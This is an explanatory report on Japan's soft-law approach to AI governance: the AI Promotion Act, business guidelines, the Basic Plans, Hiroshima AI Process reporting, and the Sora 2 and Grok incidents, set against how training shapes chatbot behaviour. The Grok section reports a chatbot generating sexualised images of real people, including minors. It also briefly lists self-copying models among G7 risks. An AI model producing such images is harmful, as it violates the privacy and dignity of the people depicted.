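# Japan's approach to AI governance and what it implies for how AI models are trained to behave

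## Background: Japan's AI institutions and how a model acquires its behaviour

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through soft law, meaning official rules or guidelines that carry no legal penalty for ignoring them. The government has also declared the goal of a society in which humans and AI collaborate, and many writers hold that Japanese culture treats machines as partners. A newer question is whether any of this should affect how AI companies train their products. It involves both the Japanese state and the making of chatbots, which people seldom discuss together.

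A man who lives alone in Osaka might tell a chatbot that it is his only friend. Should the chatbot accept being called a friend, remind him that it is software, or stay warm and ask when he last saw his sister?

Some people in Japan already take their personal worries to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). In February 2026 the Consumer Commission, a consumer-policy body within the Cabinet Office, surveyed 1,442 users about how they use it for its report *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026). In daily life, 23.3% consulted it about personal worries, and among girls aged 10 to 19 the share was 52.4%. When the Commission asked whom users found easiest to consult, conversational AI ranked behind only partners, friends and mothers. About 10% said that AI had made them less lonely, and 3% said it had made them lonelier. The Commission sampled equal numbers from every age band,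 so these totals do not represent the actual population of users. Only a minority describe AI as a friend. In a broader sample reported in the communications ministry's *個人におけるAI利用* (2026), a white-paper chapter on AI use by individuals, 38.3% of Japanese respondents described generative AI as a machine or tool and 10.9% as a friend, with more than one answer allowed.

Japanese officials have addressed cases like that of the man in Osaka in general terms. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government's current AI strategy, they noted concerns about AI's effect on human relationships and about excessive dependence on it. The people around him also have views, mostly unwritten, about loneliness, politeness and what a person can properly call a friend. The company that built the chatbot may not have considered a case like his, but it has already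 acted on some view by training the chatbot to make some replies likely and others rare.

### How training shapes a reply

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In March 2026, members of a Cabinet Office expert panel on AI and consumers said that pre-training builds a model's basic ability and post-training builds its applied ability and its conduct, according to science journalist Koiwai (2026).

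In pre-training, a program works through an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word), and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the word that came next. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it has no settled manner. Given the Osaka man's message, a model at this stage might produce a tender reply, a page of a novel, or ten more lines of the man's own complaint.

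Post-training uses examples and feedback to shape how a model behaves after it has learned from raw text. The examples are conversations with good answers, written by people or other models, and the model learns to give similar answers. Feedback usually consists of choices between two answers to the same message, made by a person or by another model standing in for one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate program that scores answers. If two answers score a and b, developers usually estimate the chance that a person prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. They then train the original model to give answers that score well.

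So the model learns the preferences of the people who compared the answers. If they tended to prefer the answer that gently mentions the sister, the model will probably mention her to the Osaka man.

Companies can define what counts as a "better" answer rather than leave it to the raters' taste. Some publish a behaviour specification, a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Staff can write training examples from it, instruct raters with it, or have another model grade answers against it. The specification affects a model's behaviour only through training or through text that the model receives along with the conversation.

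That text is the last layer. A business that deploys a model, such as a bank or a maker of companion apps, usually places its own instructions before the conversation, where the user does not see them. The user can then ask the model to be brief, speak Osaka dialect, or stop reminding them that it is a machine. Both kinds of instruction affect the model only while the text is there, and neither changes its internal numbers. Steerability is the degree to which a user or deploying business can change a model's behaviour in this way, within limits set by its developer.

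Default behaviour is what a model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. It matters because many people never ask, so the default is more or less the product they get. About 40% of the users in the Consumer Commission's survey said they did not know much about AI and just used it somehow.

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, but this definition doesn't specify which people. A model can follow its developer's intentions closely and still seem cold or far too familiar to users in another country, even if nothing went wrong in its training.

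Researchers can now match some patterns inside a model to recognisable concepts, but nobody can tell what role it will take up with a lonely man just by inspecting its internals, so people find out by testing its answers. The panel members whom Koiwai reported on called the route from question to answer a black box because people cannot interpret the numbers along the way, a description that is now a little too strong.

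### Duties, limits and manners

Discussions of AI norms often run together three things that work quite differently.

Duties on organisations require companies to do things such as assess risks, keep records, report incidents and handle complaints. For example, the Cabinet Office promised measures in the second AI Basic Plan to help businesses set up their own complaint-handling systems. A company could carry out all of these duties well without changing its chatbot's replies.

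Limits on outputs define what a system must not produce. The standard example is instructions for making a weapon. The Japanese government's current concerns include fake images of real people and unauthorised copies of their voices. Developers enforce such limits partly in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse, and partly with separate filters that block outputs after the model generates them.

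Expectations about a model's manner and role are harder to define. They cover how formally it speaks, how readily it disagrees, and whether it presents itself as a tool or a companion. A filter is of little use here because the model's manner shows in every sentence, so that manner has to come from training or instructions.

The Osaka case involves all of them. A government worried about dependence could ask companies to monitor for it, which would be a duty on organisations. It could ask that a chatbot never claim to be human, which would be a limit on outputs. Or it could hope that chatbots will encourage lonely people to see other people, which concerns their manner. We can therefore infer very little about how Japanese users want a chatbot to talk to them from evidence that Japan has few binding duties for AI companies.

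### Who makes the policy

The AI Strategic Headquarters is at the top of Japan's AI institutions. The Prime Minister heads it and every minister is a member. The AI Promotion Act, the 2025 law on promoting AI research, development and use, established it. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, supplies its secretariat.

Two ministries do much of the drafting. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) covers telecoms and the internet, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (the economy ministry) covers industrial policy. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a white paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, only these two ministries have any AI expertise, and even theirs is limited. It adds that the Cabinet Office relies on staff borrowed from them for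 short periods. The white paper attributes Japan's repeated rewriting of its AI strategies to these structural problems.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the technical body, writes evaluation guides, builds test tools and works with foreign institutes. In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office promised to expand J-AISI's technical staff and have it evaluate the most capable models, with national security in mind.

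The main dates come from CSIS for the early years and, from 2023 on, largely from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026):

- **2017:** The communications ministry publishes draft guidelines for AI research and development.
- **March 2019:** The government adopts the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.
- **January 2022:** The economy ministry issues non-binding guidelines on putting AI principles into practice.
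- **May 2023:** The G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, launch the Hiroshima AI Process, which produces a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- **February 2024:** Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations found J-AISI.
- **April 2024:** The communications and economy ministries publish the AI Guidelines for Business, which merge their earlier guidelines.
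- **28 May 2025:** The Diet, Japan's parliament, passes the AI Promotion Act.
- **1 September 2025:** The Act takes full effect, and the government sets up the AI Strategic Headquarters.
- **19 December 2025:** The Headquarters adopts a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI.
- **23 December 2025:** The Cabinet adopts its first strategy under the Act, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025).
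- **14 July 2026:** The second AI Basic Plan replaces it.

The second plan came less than seven months after the first. The Cabinet Office said the reason was the spread of agentic AI, which means systems that plan, act, check the results and revise their own plans. It intends, in principle, to review the plan every year.

### Whose models people in Japan use

None of these bodies trained the chatbot in Osaka. An American company very probably did.

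Use of generative AI in Japan has grown fast from a low base. *令和８年版情報通信白書（概要）* (2026), the summary of the communications ministry's white paper, reports that 58.8% of people surveyed had used it at least once, against 26.7% a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from the addition of 15-to-19-year-olds to the sample, 91.7% of whom had used it. Among people aged 20 and over, the figure was 52.2%, still nearly double the previous year's. Usage was 75.6% in both the United States and Germany, and 93.6% in China. The ministry ran the survey online in January and February 2026, with 1,236 responses from Japan, and an online sample may well overstate usage.

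Figures for particular services are scarcer and weaker. The best available come from a company survey that Washinmura (2026) reposted in April:

| Service | Developer | Use at work | Private use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemini | Google | about 50% | about 50% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 45.0% | 23.7% |

The exact percentages should not be given much weight, but other evidence also suggests that ChatGPT leads. In the Consumer Commission's survey, it ranked third among the digital services respondents said they use often, behind YouTube and the messaging app LINE. The communications ministry notes that ChatGPT's Japanese nickname, "Chappy", was nominated for the country's best-known buzzword award at the end of 2025, which suggests that people talk about it a good deal.

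In a March 2026 survey by the research firm Teikoku Databank, which received 10,312 valid responses, 34.5% of Japanese firms used generative AI (Kyodo News, *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers use generative AI*, 2026). The share was 63.6% among firms with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6% among those with five or fewer.

Japanese models include tsuzumi, from the telecoms group NTT, and PLaMo, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. In *AIの爆発的な進展の動向*, a section of an earlier white paper on AI's rapid progress, the communications ministry described domestic model development as active but conceded that foreign technology giants and well-funded foreign start-ups lead the field and that Japan's presence is not especially strong. The economy ministry supports Japanese developers through its GENIAC programme. GENIAC (2026) reported that 18 of its selected companies took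 part in an event in May 2025 to meet customers and investors.

For now, a few American companies make the training choices that matter most to Japanese users, and the government is uneasy about that. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office warned against excessive dependence on any one country or company, and called for trustworthy AI "based on Japan's culture and customs" and stronger domestic skills in both pre-training and post-training. The state is also a large customer. About 180,000 government employees are using AI through an in-house system, GENAI, which the Cabinet Office wants to keep from relying too heavily on any single supplier or model. Even if it trains no models itself, a buyer of that size can write its own instructions for a model and ask suppliers for different defaults.

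A Japanese developer's control over a model's behaviour depends on whether it trains the model from scratch or builds on an existing one. In a note on competition published by the OECD, the Japan Fair Trade Commission described the usual structure of the market as two layers, a pre-trained foundation model and a version of it fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular task or field. The two layers can come from different companies in different countries. A Tokyo firm that fine-tunes a foreign model can change how the model greets a user, but it inherits the pre-training and any earlier post-training that its own work does not override.

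## Soft law: what Japan asks of AI companies and how it is enforced

American companies train most of the chatbots used in Japan. The Japanese government deals with these companies mainly through soft law, which officials write but cannot enforce with fines.

Self-regulation differs from soft law because the company writes the rules. xAI's acceptable use policy for its chatbot Grok prohibited the sexualisation of children, but Grok still produced images of minors in minimal clothing, as Bloomberg reported in *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Because the policy was xAI's own, enforcing it was up to xAI.

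Soft law also differs from having no regulation. If a company disregards a published government guideline, officials, customers and journalists can hold that against it. Ordinary law applies regardless, so someone who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners commits fraud whether or not a ministry has written a guideline about chatbots.

### Why the government prefers goals to detailed duties

The communications and economy ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business* (version 1.2, 2026) gives the fullest official defence of the approach. The ministries argue that AI changes faster than anyone can write and enforce a law, and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. They also hope AI will help with the labour shortage in an ageing country, which gives them another reason to avoid slowing innovation. They therefore chose goal-based guidelines, which describe the result officials want and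 let companies work out how to reach it.

In a Cabinet Office summary of the AI Promotion Act, officials justified the law by saying that Japan is behind in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens are uneasy about the technology. They wanted to deal with the risks and still make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI.

The argument about speed is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker reason to make the goals non-binding. Parliament could pass a short binding goal, such as a duty to take reasonable care that a chatbot does not encourage self-harm, and let a regulator revise the details every few months. Seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council took a similar position in June 2026. They wanted Japan to move from detailed specifications to rules about performance and outcomes, but also to add or tighten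 rules where the risk warrants it and to strengthen enforcement. So the case against penalties rests mostly on the claim about innovation, which is hard to check because nobody can count the products Japan would have lost under stricter rules.

The ministries call their working method agile governance, which means setting goals and revising the rules in repeated cycles instead of fixing detailed obligations in advance. The two ministries describe the cycle for a company roughly as follows:

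1. Analyse the benefits and risks of the system, and how far society accepts it.
2. Decide whether to go ahead at all, and if so set goals for managing the risks.
3. Design a management system to meet those goals, run it, and explain it to outsiders.
4. Monitor whether it works, and improve it.
5. Look again at the outside world, including new laws, and change the goals if necessary.

Suppose the maker of a companion app notices a lot of late-night messages from lonely users. It might set a goal of limiting dependence, train its model to ask about friends and family, and then watch how users respond. The company would need a different method if the questions irritated users and they moved to a rival's app, and it might need a different goal if good research showed that long conversations did these users no harm.

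This is a sensible way to manage something that nobody fully understands. Its weakness is that the company both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

### The AI Promotion Act by article

The AI Promotion Act has 28 articles, most of which assign tasks to the government. The government's English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), contains no fines, licensing requirements or power to order a product off the market.

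Most of the basic principles in Article 3 concern national strength, such as keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan, making its industries more competitive and taking a leading role in international cooperation. Only paragraph 4 deals mainly with harm. It requires transparency and other necessary measures because using AI for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways could make crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement easier.

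Article 7 sets out the responsibilities of anyone who develops or provides AI products and services, or who uses AI in a business. These companies should try to become more efficient through active use of AI, which is an unusual provision in a law about technological risk. They also "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, whereas Articles 6 and 8 only require research institutes and citizens to try to cooperate. But no article sets out any consequence for a company that refuses to cooperate.

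Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and it is the legal basis for the guideline that the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted in December 2025.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to an enforcement power. It requires the government to collect information about AI trends and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests. Based on its findings, the government gives guidance, advice and information to businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". That phrase is broad, but it probably could not support a fine or a ban, since the Act provides for neither.

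Article 18 requires the AI Basic Plan. The Headquarters drafts it, the Prime Minister submits it to the Cabinet for a decision, and the government then publishes it. The plan sets out work for ministries and affects companies only through what those ministries then do.

Under Article 25, the Headquarters can request documents and explanations from public bodies. It can also ask private parties for cooperation, but only where it finds this particularly necessary, and it cannot compel them. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working and take any measures it finds necessary as a result.

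### The December 2025 guideline

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) lists ten elements to consider: human-centricity, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. The Headquarters deliberately gives no single definition or standard of appropriateness, because both the risks and people's tolerance of them may change.

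The requests to businesses are more specific, and the Headquarters says they also cover overseas companies. A business should have a process for finding and managing risks throughout a system's life, and its management should be involved. It should give users enough information to use the system properly, including the system's limits and any prohibited uses. It should work to suppress false statements, discriminatory outputs, deepfakes and sexually altered images, and develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made something. Companies that operate AI systems should also plan for outages.

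The most pointed passages concern training data. If someone asks a company to disclose what it trained on, the Headquarters wants the company to respond as far as possible. Even when the answer is a trade secret, the company should first consider the request sincerely and discuss it. Businesses whose AI has a large social impact should also look for ways to return benefits to intellectual property holders.

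There are sections for governments and citizens too. When an expert panel discussed a draft in November 2025, Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan warned that the commanding tone of the citizens' section might lead people to think it imposes legal duties, according to the panel's minutes. Soft law in general is easy to misread this way, because officials write it in the language of obligation and readers have to know the background to tell that it isn't binding.

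### Version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business

The AI Guidelines for Business are longer and deal more directly with companies' daily work. The two ministries sort companies by role, and one company can have several roles at once.

| Role | Who it covers | Examples of what the ministries ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | Companies that build and train AI systems | Check training data for illegal content and unfair bias; build in guardrails; keep development records; tell providers about foreseeable risks and the safe range of use |
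| AI provider | Companies that put AI into a product or service | Stay within the developer's range of use; check how users' circumstances differ from what the developer expected; disclose that AI is in use; check periodically that customers use it for proper purposes |
| AI business user | Companies that use AI in their work | Follow the provider's instructions; check outputs before relying on them; avoid entering personal data improperly; tell people when AI helps to evaluate them, and have a human make the judgement |

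In the case of the lonely man in Osaka, an American company might be the developer, and the maker of a companion app might be the provider. The man has no duties under the Guidelines because he is not using AI for business, but the companies should consider people like him.

The ministries ask for effort in proportion to risk, so a company would put more effort into a system that screens job applicants than into one that suggests recipes. They also list ten common principles, which overlap heavily with the ten elements in the Headquarters' guideline. But the Headquarters' guideline has a basis in the Act and is meant for everyone, while the ministries wrote theirs as a practical reference for companies. Other Japanese AI guidelines must now be consistent with the Headquarters' guideline.

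A few passages come close to addressing how models should behave. The ministries' definition of a developer includes responsibility for post-training, specifically for adjustments that keep a model's behaviour in line with human intentions and values. The ministries also ask companies not to build systems for manipulating people's decisions or emotions, and to take countermeasures against heavy dependence on AI. They mention default settings only as one example of how to help users make choices.

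None of this settles the Osaka case, because a developer could follow the Guidelines faithfully and train the model either to accept being called a friend or to decline gently.

On AI agents, version 1.2 mainly provides definitions. The two ministries define an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. The main text sets no duties specific to agents, but general principles still apply, including that humans should be able to control a system as necessary. A draft guideline on AI security from the communications ministry left agents out because the ministry thought the technology too unsettled for anyone to identify the threats reliably, according to *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (Ishikawa, Sakurada and colleagues, 2026), a monthly report by lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi. This weakens the argument that guidelines keep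 up with technology better than laws do, since companies were already deploying agents by then. The Cabinet Office built its whole July 2026 plan around them.

### From a request to a lawsuit

No official document sets out a ladder of enforcement, but the Act and the government's conduct so far suggest one.

Enforcement begins when officials learn of a problem, often from the news, and ask the company for information or improvements. The company has a duty to cooperate under Article 7, but there is no sanction if it doesn't. If the company does too little, the government can issue guidance under Article 16. Guidance has a firmer legal basis than a request but is no more binding.

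Publicity also puts pressure on companies. The Act has no article on naming companies, but ministers can tell a press conference which company they have written to and whether it has replied. The communications and economy ministries openly warn businesses that if society judges a company's efforts to be inappropriate or insufficient, the company may lose opportunities and find it difficult to maintain its value.

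The laws that bind everyone come next, including the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, copyright law, the Product Liability Act, criminal law and tort law, under which people can claim damages for a wrong done to them. Breaking these laws has real consequences, but somebody has to prove a case first.

That can be very difficult, as an economy ministry study group on AI and civil liability has found. Ishikawa and colleagues describe one of the group's hypothetical cases, in which a company sells an AI system that sorts rental applicants into "pass", "human review required" and "fail". The system refers one applicant to human review, and the estate agent's staff turn them down. The applicant then hears that a colleague much like them passed and got a similar flat. The applicant suspects bias but can't see inside the system, and it is unclear how much care the vendor and the estate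 agent each owed them.

In another case, a delivery robot works in a warehouse for several years without trouble and then hits an employee. In one variation, the robot's AI misdiagnoses a fault and the robot catches fire; in a second, a software update introduces a serious bug. The group asked whether each would count as a defect under the Product Liability Act, and how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the warehouse company.

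Ishikawa and colleagues expected the group to examine next how the AI Guidelines for Business relate to civil liability. If judges treated the Guidelines as a measure of reasonable care, a company that ignored them could have to pay damages, even though the Guidelines themselves carry no penalty.

The government is also trying an approach between a guideline and a duty. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office published a draft "comply or explain" code on generative AI and intellectual property, under which a company either follows each principle or explains why it doesn't. Companies would disclose on their websites how they protect intellectual property, and would answer certain requests for information from people in legal proceedings and from people who had generated content with their systems. The code would apply to foreign companies whose services are available in Japan. Experts and industry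 criticised the draft, and Ishikawa and colleagues thought it might well change before it was finalised.

### Sora 2 and the anime characters

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with sound from written instructions. Many clips imitating famous anime and manga characters soon appeared on social media. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025), the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to take measures to prevent copyright infringement, and Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, told reporters about the request four days later.

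This was a plain request, the first step on the ladder, and the Cabinet Office needed no special power to make it. Hypebeast's *Irreplaceable Treasures* (2025) reported that officials hinted they might use the AI Promotion Act if voluntary compliance failed. The Act had been in full effect for only five weeks, and the Headquarters adopted its guideline ten weeks later.

Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2* (2025) records that the minister's statement of 10 October included plans by OpenAI for an opt-out system for rights holders, more transparency about training data and stronger content filters. At first sight, this looks like a quick success for soft law.

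OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed controls in a blog post of 4 October, according to the news aggregator Ground News' *Japanese Government Makes Formal Request For OpenAI To Stop Copyright Infringement*. The Cabinet Office made its request two days later, when OpenAI already faced a backlash over copyright, so the request cannot explain that promise. It may have had some influence on OpenAI's later plans, particularly on training data, which Altman's reported promise did not cover, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The announced plans are also weaker evidence of compliance than a working filter would be.

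Copyright law was available throughout, but it depends heavily on rights holders being willing to sue. Yohei Sadoshima, who runs the creators' agency Cork, told the government's expert panel in November 2025 that Japanese publishers, film companies and games companies had only raised the issue. American AI companies, in contrast, seemed to be settling the rules through litigation. Sadoshima thought Japan would run out of time if it left the matter to private companies. On this view, a government request is useful because it partly makes up for rights holders who rarely sue, but it leaves the legal question open.

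### Grok and the sexualised images

A more serious case involved Grok, which users of the social network X could ask to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress the people pictured. AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, collected about 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Its report, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that around half depicted people in minimal attire, mostly women. The sample began six days after the Headquarters had asked companies, including overseas ones, to suppress sexually altered images.

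Japan's Cabinet Office asked X Corp for immediate improvements and sent written questions about how the company prevents violations of privacy and likeness rights, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that X had not responded and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if things did not improve, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama (2026), citing Kyodo News, reported that the government wanted X to report its plan for fixing the problem and might issue guidance based on the AI law if it saw no improvement. So this too was a request, though the government had already drawn some public attention to the matter and could still issue guidance under Article 16.

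By then X had changed a lot. After 9 January it restricted image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) harshly criticised this because X was making money from the restriction and had left the capability in place. By 13–14 January, however, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%. Late on 14 January, xAI announced that it had stopped users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

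Minimal attire is only a rough measure of abuse, because some people in swimsuits don't mind being seen in them. But a fall of that size in two weeks very probably reflects a real change to the system. The change was incomplete. AI Forensics found that people could still generate far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X.

Japan's request does not explain this well. Onoda spoke two days after xAI's announcement, so the request could have contributed only if the Cabinet Office had approached X privately some time before. Several governments with stronger powers had acted earlier or at about the same time:

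- France called the content "clearly illegal" on 2 January and raised a possible violation of EU law, as Bloomberg reported.
- Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, credited the Online Safety Act with providing the tools to hold X to account, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*.
- The European Commission said on 14 January that it would use its full enforcement powers under the Digital Services Act if X's changes failed (Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X's promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026)).
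- California's attorney general investigated xAI and sent it a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026).
- Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines restricted access to Grok, as Invezz noted.

Foreign pressure explains X's improvements much better than Japanese soft law does. Japan benefited from changes that X had already begun to make while other governments were threatening it with investigations and bans. So many governments acted within a fortnight that nobody can say which of them led X to act, and bad publicity may have been enough.

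### Can companies simply ignore it?

Critics of soft law can point to X, which had not replied when a minister announced that the government had asked it to act immediately. A small firm with no brand to protect might find it even easier to ignore a guideline.

Some of the government's own advisers, who broadly support the approach, share part of this worry. At the November 2025 panel meeting, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, said writing guidelines was not enough and the government needed a way to find out whether businesses followed them. Ikegai wanted more specific guidance, and progress reports from the companies whose models affect daily life most. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo thought the key to making soft law effective was to reward companies that govern their AI well, much as some investors favour firms with good environmental and social records. Miho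 Naganuma of the electronics company NEC also wanted companies to get credit for reporting their good practices, and warned that obligations unique to Japan would raise costs for firms that sell abroad.

Defenders reply that reputation and existing law are the main restraints on AI companies. X reportedly has tens of millions of users in Japan, and OpenAI has a very large business there, so neither can entirely ignore what the government and the public think. A company that causes provable harm can still be sued for damages or prosecuted. In their view, detailed AI duties would mostly add paperwork for companies that already behave well.

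This reply works best where the harm is public. Anyone on X could see what Grok was producing, and anyone who knew the characters could recognise them in a Sora clip. But when a chatbot encourages a user to rely on it night after night, nobody else sees it. The user's experience is unlikely to damage the company's reputation, and the user would struggle to show a court what they had lost or why. Here soft law depends on companies looking for problems that no one else would notice. Ikegai's point about monitoring therefore seems the most important of the panel's suggestions.

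In both incidents, Japan asked for a limit on outputs that many people elsewhere also wanted. Nobody yet knows how an American company would respond in the hardest case, where Japan alone asks it to change a chatbot's manner, for example to make it more formal with elderly users. The company could make the change for Japanese users with modest effort, but it would face few consequences if it declined.

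Japan's regulation of digital platforms offers a model for closer supervision of AI companies. Under the law on the transparency of digital platforms, the economy ministry evaluates designated online marketplaces, app stores and advertising businesses, using the companies' own reports, complaints to a consultation desk, expert opinions and public comments. The companies must then make voluntary efforts to improve in light of the results. Ishikawa and colleagues call this co-regulation. In its December 2025 evaluation, the ministry found, among other things, that marketplaces were defining "complaints" too narrowly, a detail that would probably be missed without regular inspection. The AI Promotion Act does not provide for similar regular evaluations.

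### From the first Basic Plan to a review of the Act

The Cabinet's first AI Basic Plan, from December 2025, mostly continued the existing approach to governance. According to Ishikawa and colleagues, the Cabinet promised to repeat a cycle of planning, action, checking and correction throughout the life of AI systems, strengthen safety evaluation, act against malicious use, and lead in international rule-making such as the Hiroshima AI Process. Revising the plan every year was part of the agile method.

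In the second plan, from July 2026, the Cabinet Office sounds more worried. It describes the risks as increasingly complex and serious, and now calls for "responsible agile governance". It wants to combine rule changes with technical controls built into AI models and better management inside organisations. The AI Strategic Headquarters will gather information on incidents and technical trends from government and the private sector, and prompt ministries to re-examine their own rules in response. The government also intends to speed up its Article 16 investigations.

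Agents get more attention than they did in the March guidelines. The Cabinet Office plans rules for government bodies that introduce agents, and will continue to examine who should bear responsibility when an agent causes damage. It also plans guidance on how tort law applies to the unauthorised use of people's voices, and will consider whether to amend the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. There will be more public advice services for people harmed by AI. All of these measures would make existing law easier to use, as it must be if defenders of soft law are to rely on it.

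The most significant commitment is to review the AI Promotion Act "proactively and continuously" because of highly capable frontier AI. The Act already required a review but set no deadline. The government added the review to its current programme about ten months after the Act took full effect.

The plan's section on governance contains no fines for any kind of AI and does not define a high-risk category. The review might lead to fines for high-risk AI, but the government has not committed to them. It could just as well require the largest developers to report to it, as Ikegai proposed, or adopt stronger powers to demand information, so that a company in X's position would at least have to answer the letter.

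## Voluntary commitment: the Hiroshima AI Process and its public reports

Japan cannot compel AI companies to answer its inquiries, but it helped set up an international scheme in which companies publicly answer a standard list of questions. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which make the three chatbots that seem to be most popular in Japan, have all taken part.

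### What the G7 agreed in 2023

On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of eleven Guiding Principles and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, and said both would be reviewed and updated as the technology changed. The Code builds on the principles with eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Under the Code, which is voluntary, companies should match their effort to the risk.

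| Actions | What the G7 asks companies to do | Effect on a model's replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Test for serious risks before and after release, watch for misuse, and fix problems | Indirect, when a company retrains a model to fix a problem |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Publish what a system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and adopt and disclose risk policies | None |
| 6 | Protect models and data from thieves and disloyal staff | None |
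| 7 | Mark AI-generated content, and let people know when they are dealing with AI | Some, though a label on the screen may be enough |
| 8 and 9 | Fund safety research, and build AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Very little |
| 10 | Help to develop technical standards, and use them | None |
| 11 | Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property | Some, since data and fine-tuning affect what a model repeats |

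Most of this concerns how a company manages risk. Action 1 relates more directly to the model itself, because the G7 lists risks that companies should test for. These risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful bias, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A company that finds one of these problems will probably limit the model's outputs, partly through post-training.

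In Action 7, the most relevant to the lonely man in Osaka, the G7 encourages companies to use labels or disclaimers to tell people they are interacting with an AI system. But a companion app could do that in small print under the conversation while its model generated messages about how happy it was to be his only friend. The G7 mentions children and vulnerable groups in Action 8, but only as a subject for research. None of the eleven actions deals with a model's manner or whether it should discourage dependence.

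### How a company reports

A code without follow-up would be easy to endorse and forget, so in March 2024 the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, for monitoring tools. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries that summer and opened the scheme on 7 February 2025, according to a timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

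The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives the rules, which work roughly as follows:

1. An organisation based in an eligible country commits to the Code. It can be a developer, but it can also be a business that deploys or provides other companies' systems.
2. It answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
3. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered everything and that its links work. They may ask for further information in private, but they do not assess whether the answers are true.
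4. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", a form of public recognition.
5. The organisation reports again at least every 12 months.

The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for reporting late, ignoring follow-up requests, giving inaccurate answers or acting out of line with its own report. Since nobody at the OECD checks the substance of the reports, an outsider would normally have to discover inaccurate answers or conduct that contradicts a report. The company would then lose its listing on a web page.

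The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how a company identifies risks, manages them, publishes information, governs itself, labels AI content, funds research and serves wider human interests. Only one question, about how users know they are dealing with AI, concerned what a user sees in a conversation. None concerned culture, language, or how a model should treat people in different countries.

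The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has separate tracks for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy them, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. The separate tracks should help with companion apps, where the app maker often knows far more about its lonely users than the company that trained the model. The OECD (2026) also simplified the form for small firms, extended it to newer technology such as agents, and linked it to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

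### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. CAIDP counted 25 organisations by 4 May 2026. By 30 November 2026 the OECD's register contained 60 reports from 44 organisations, including 35 reports published in October and November 2026.

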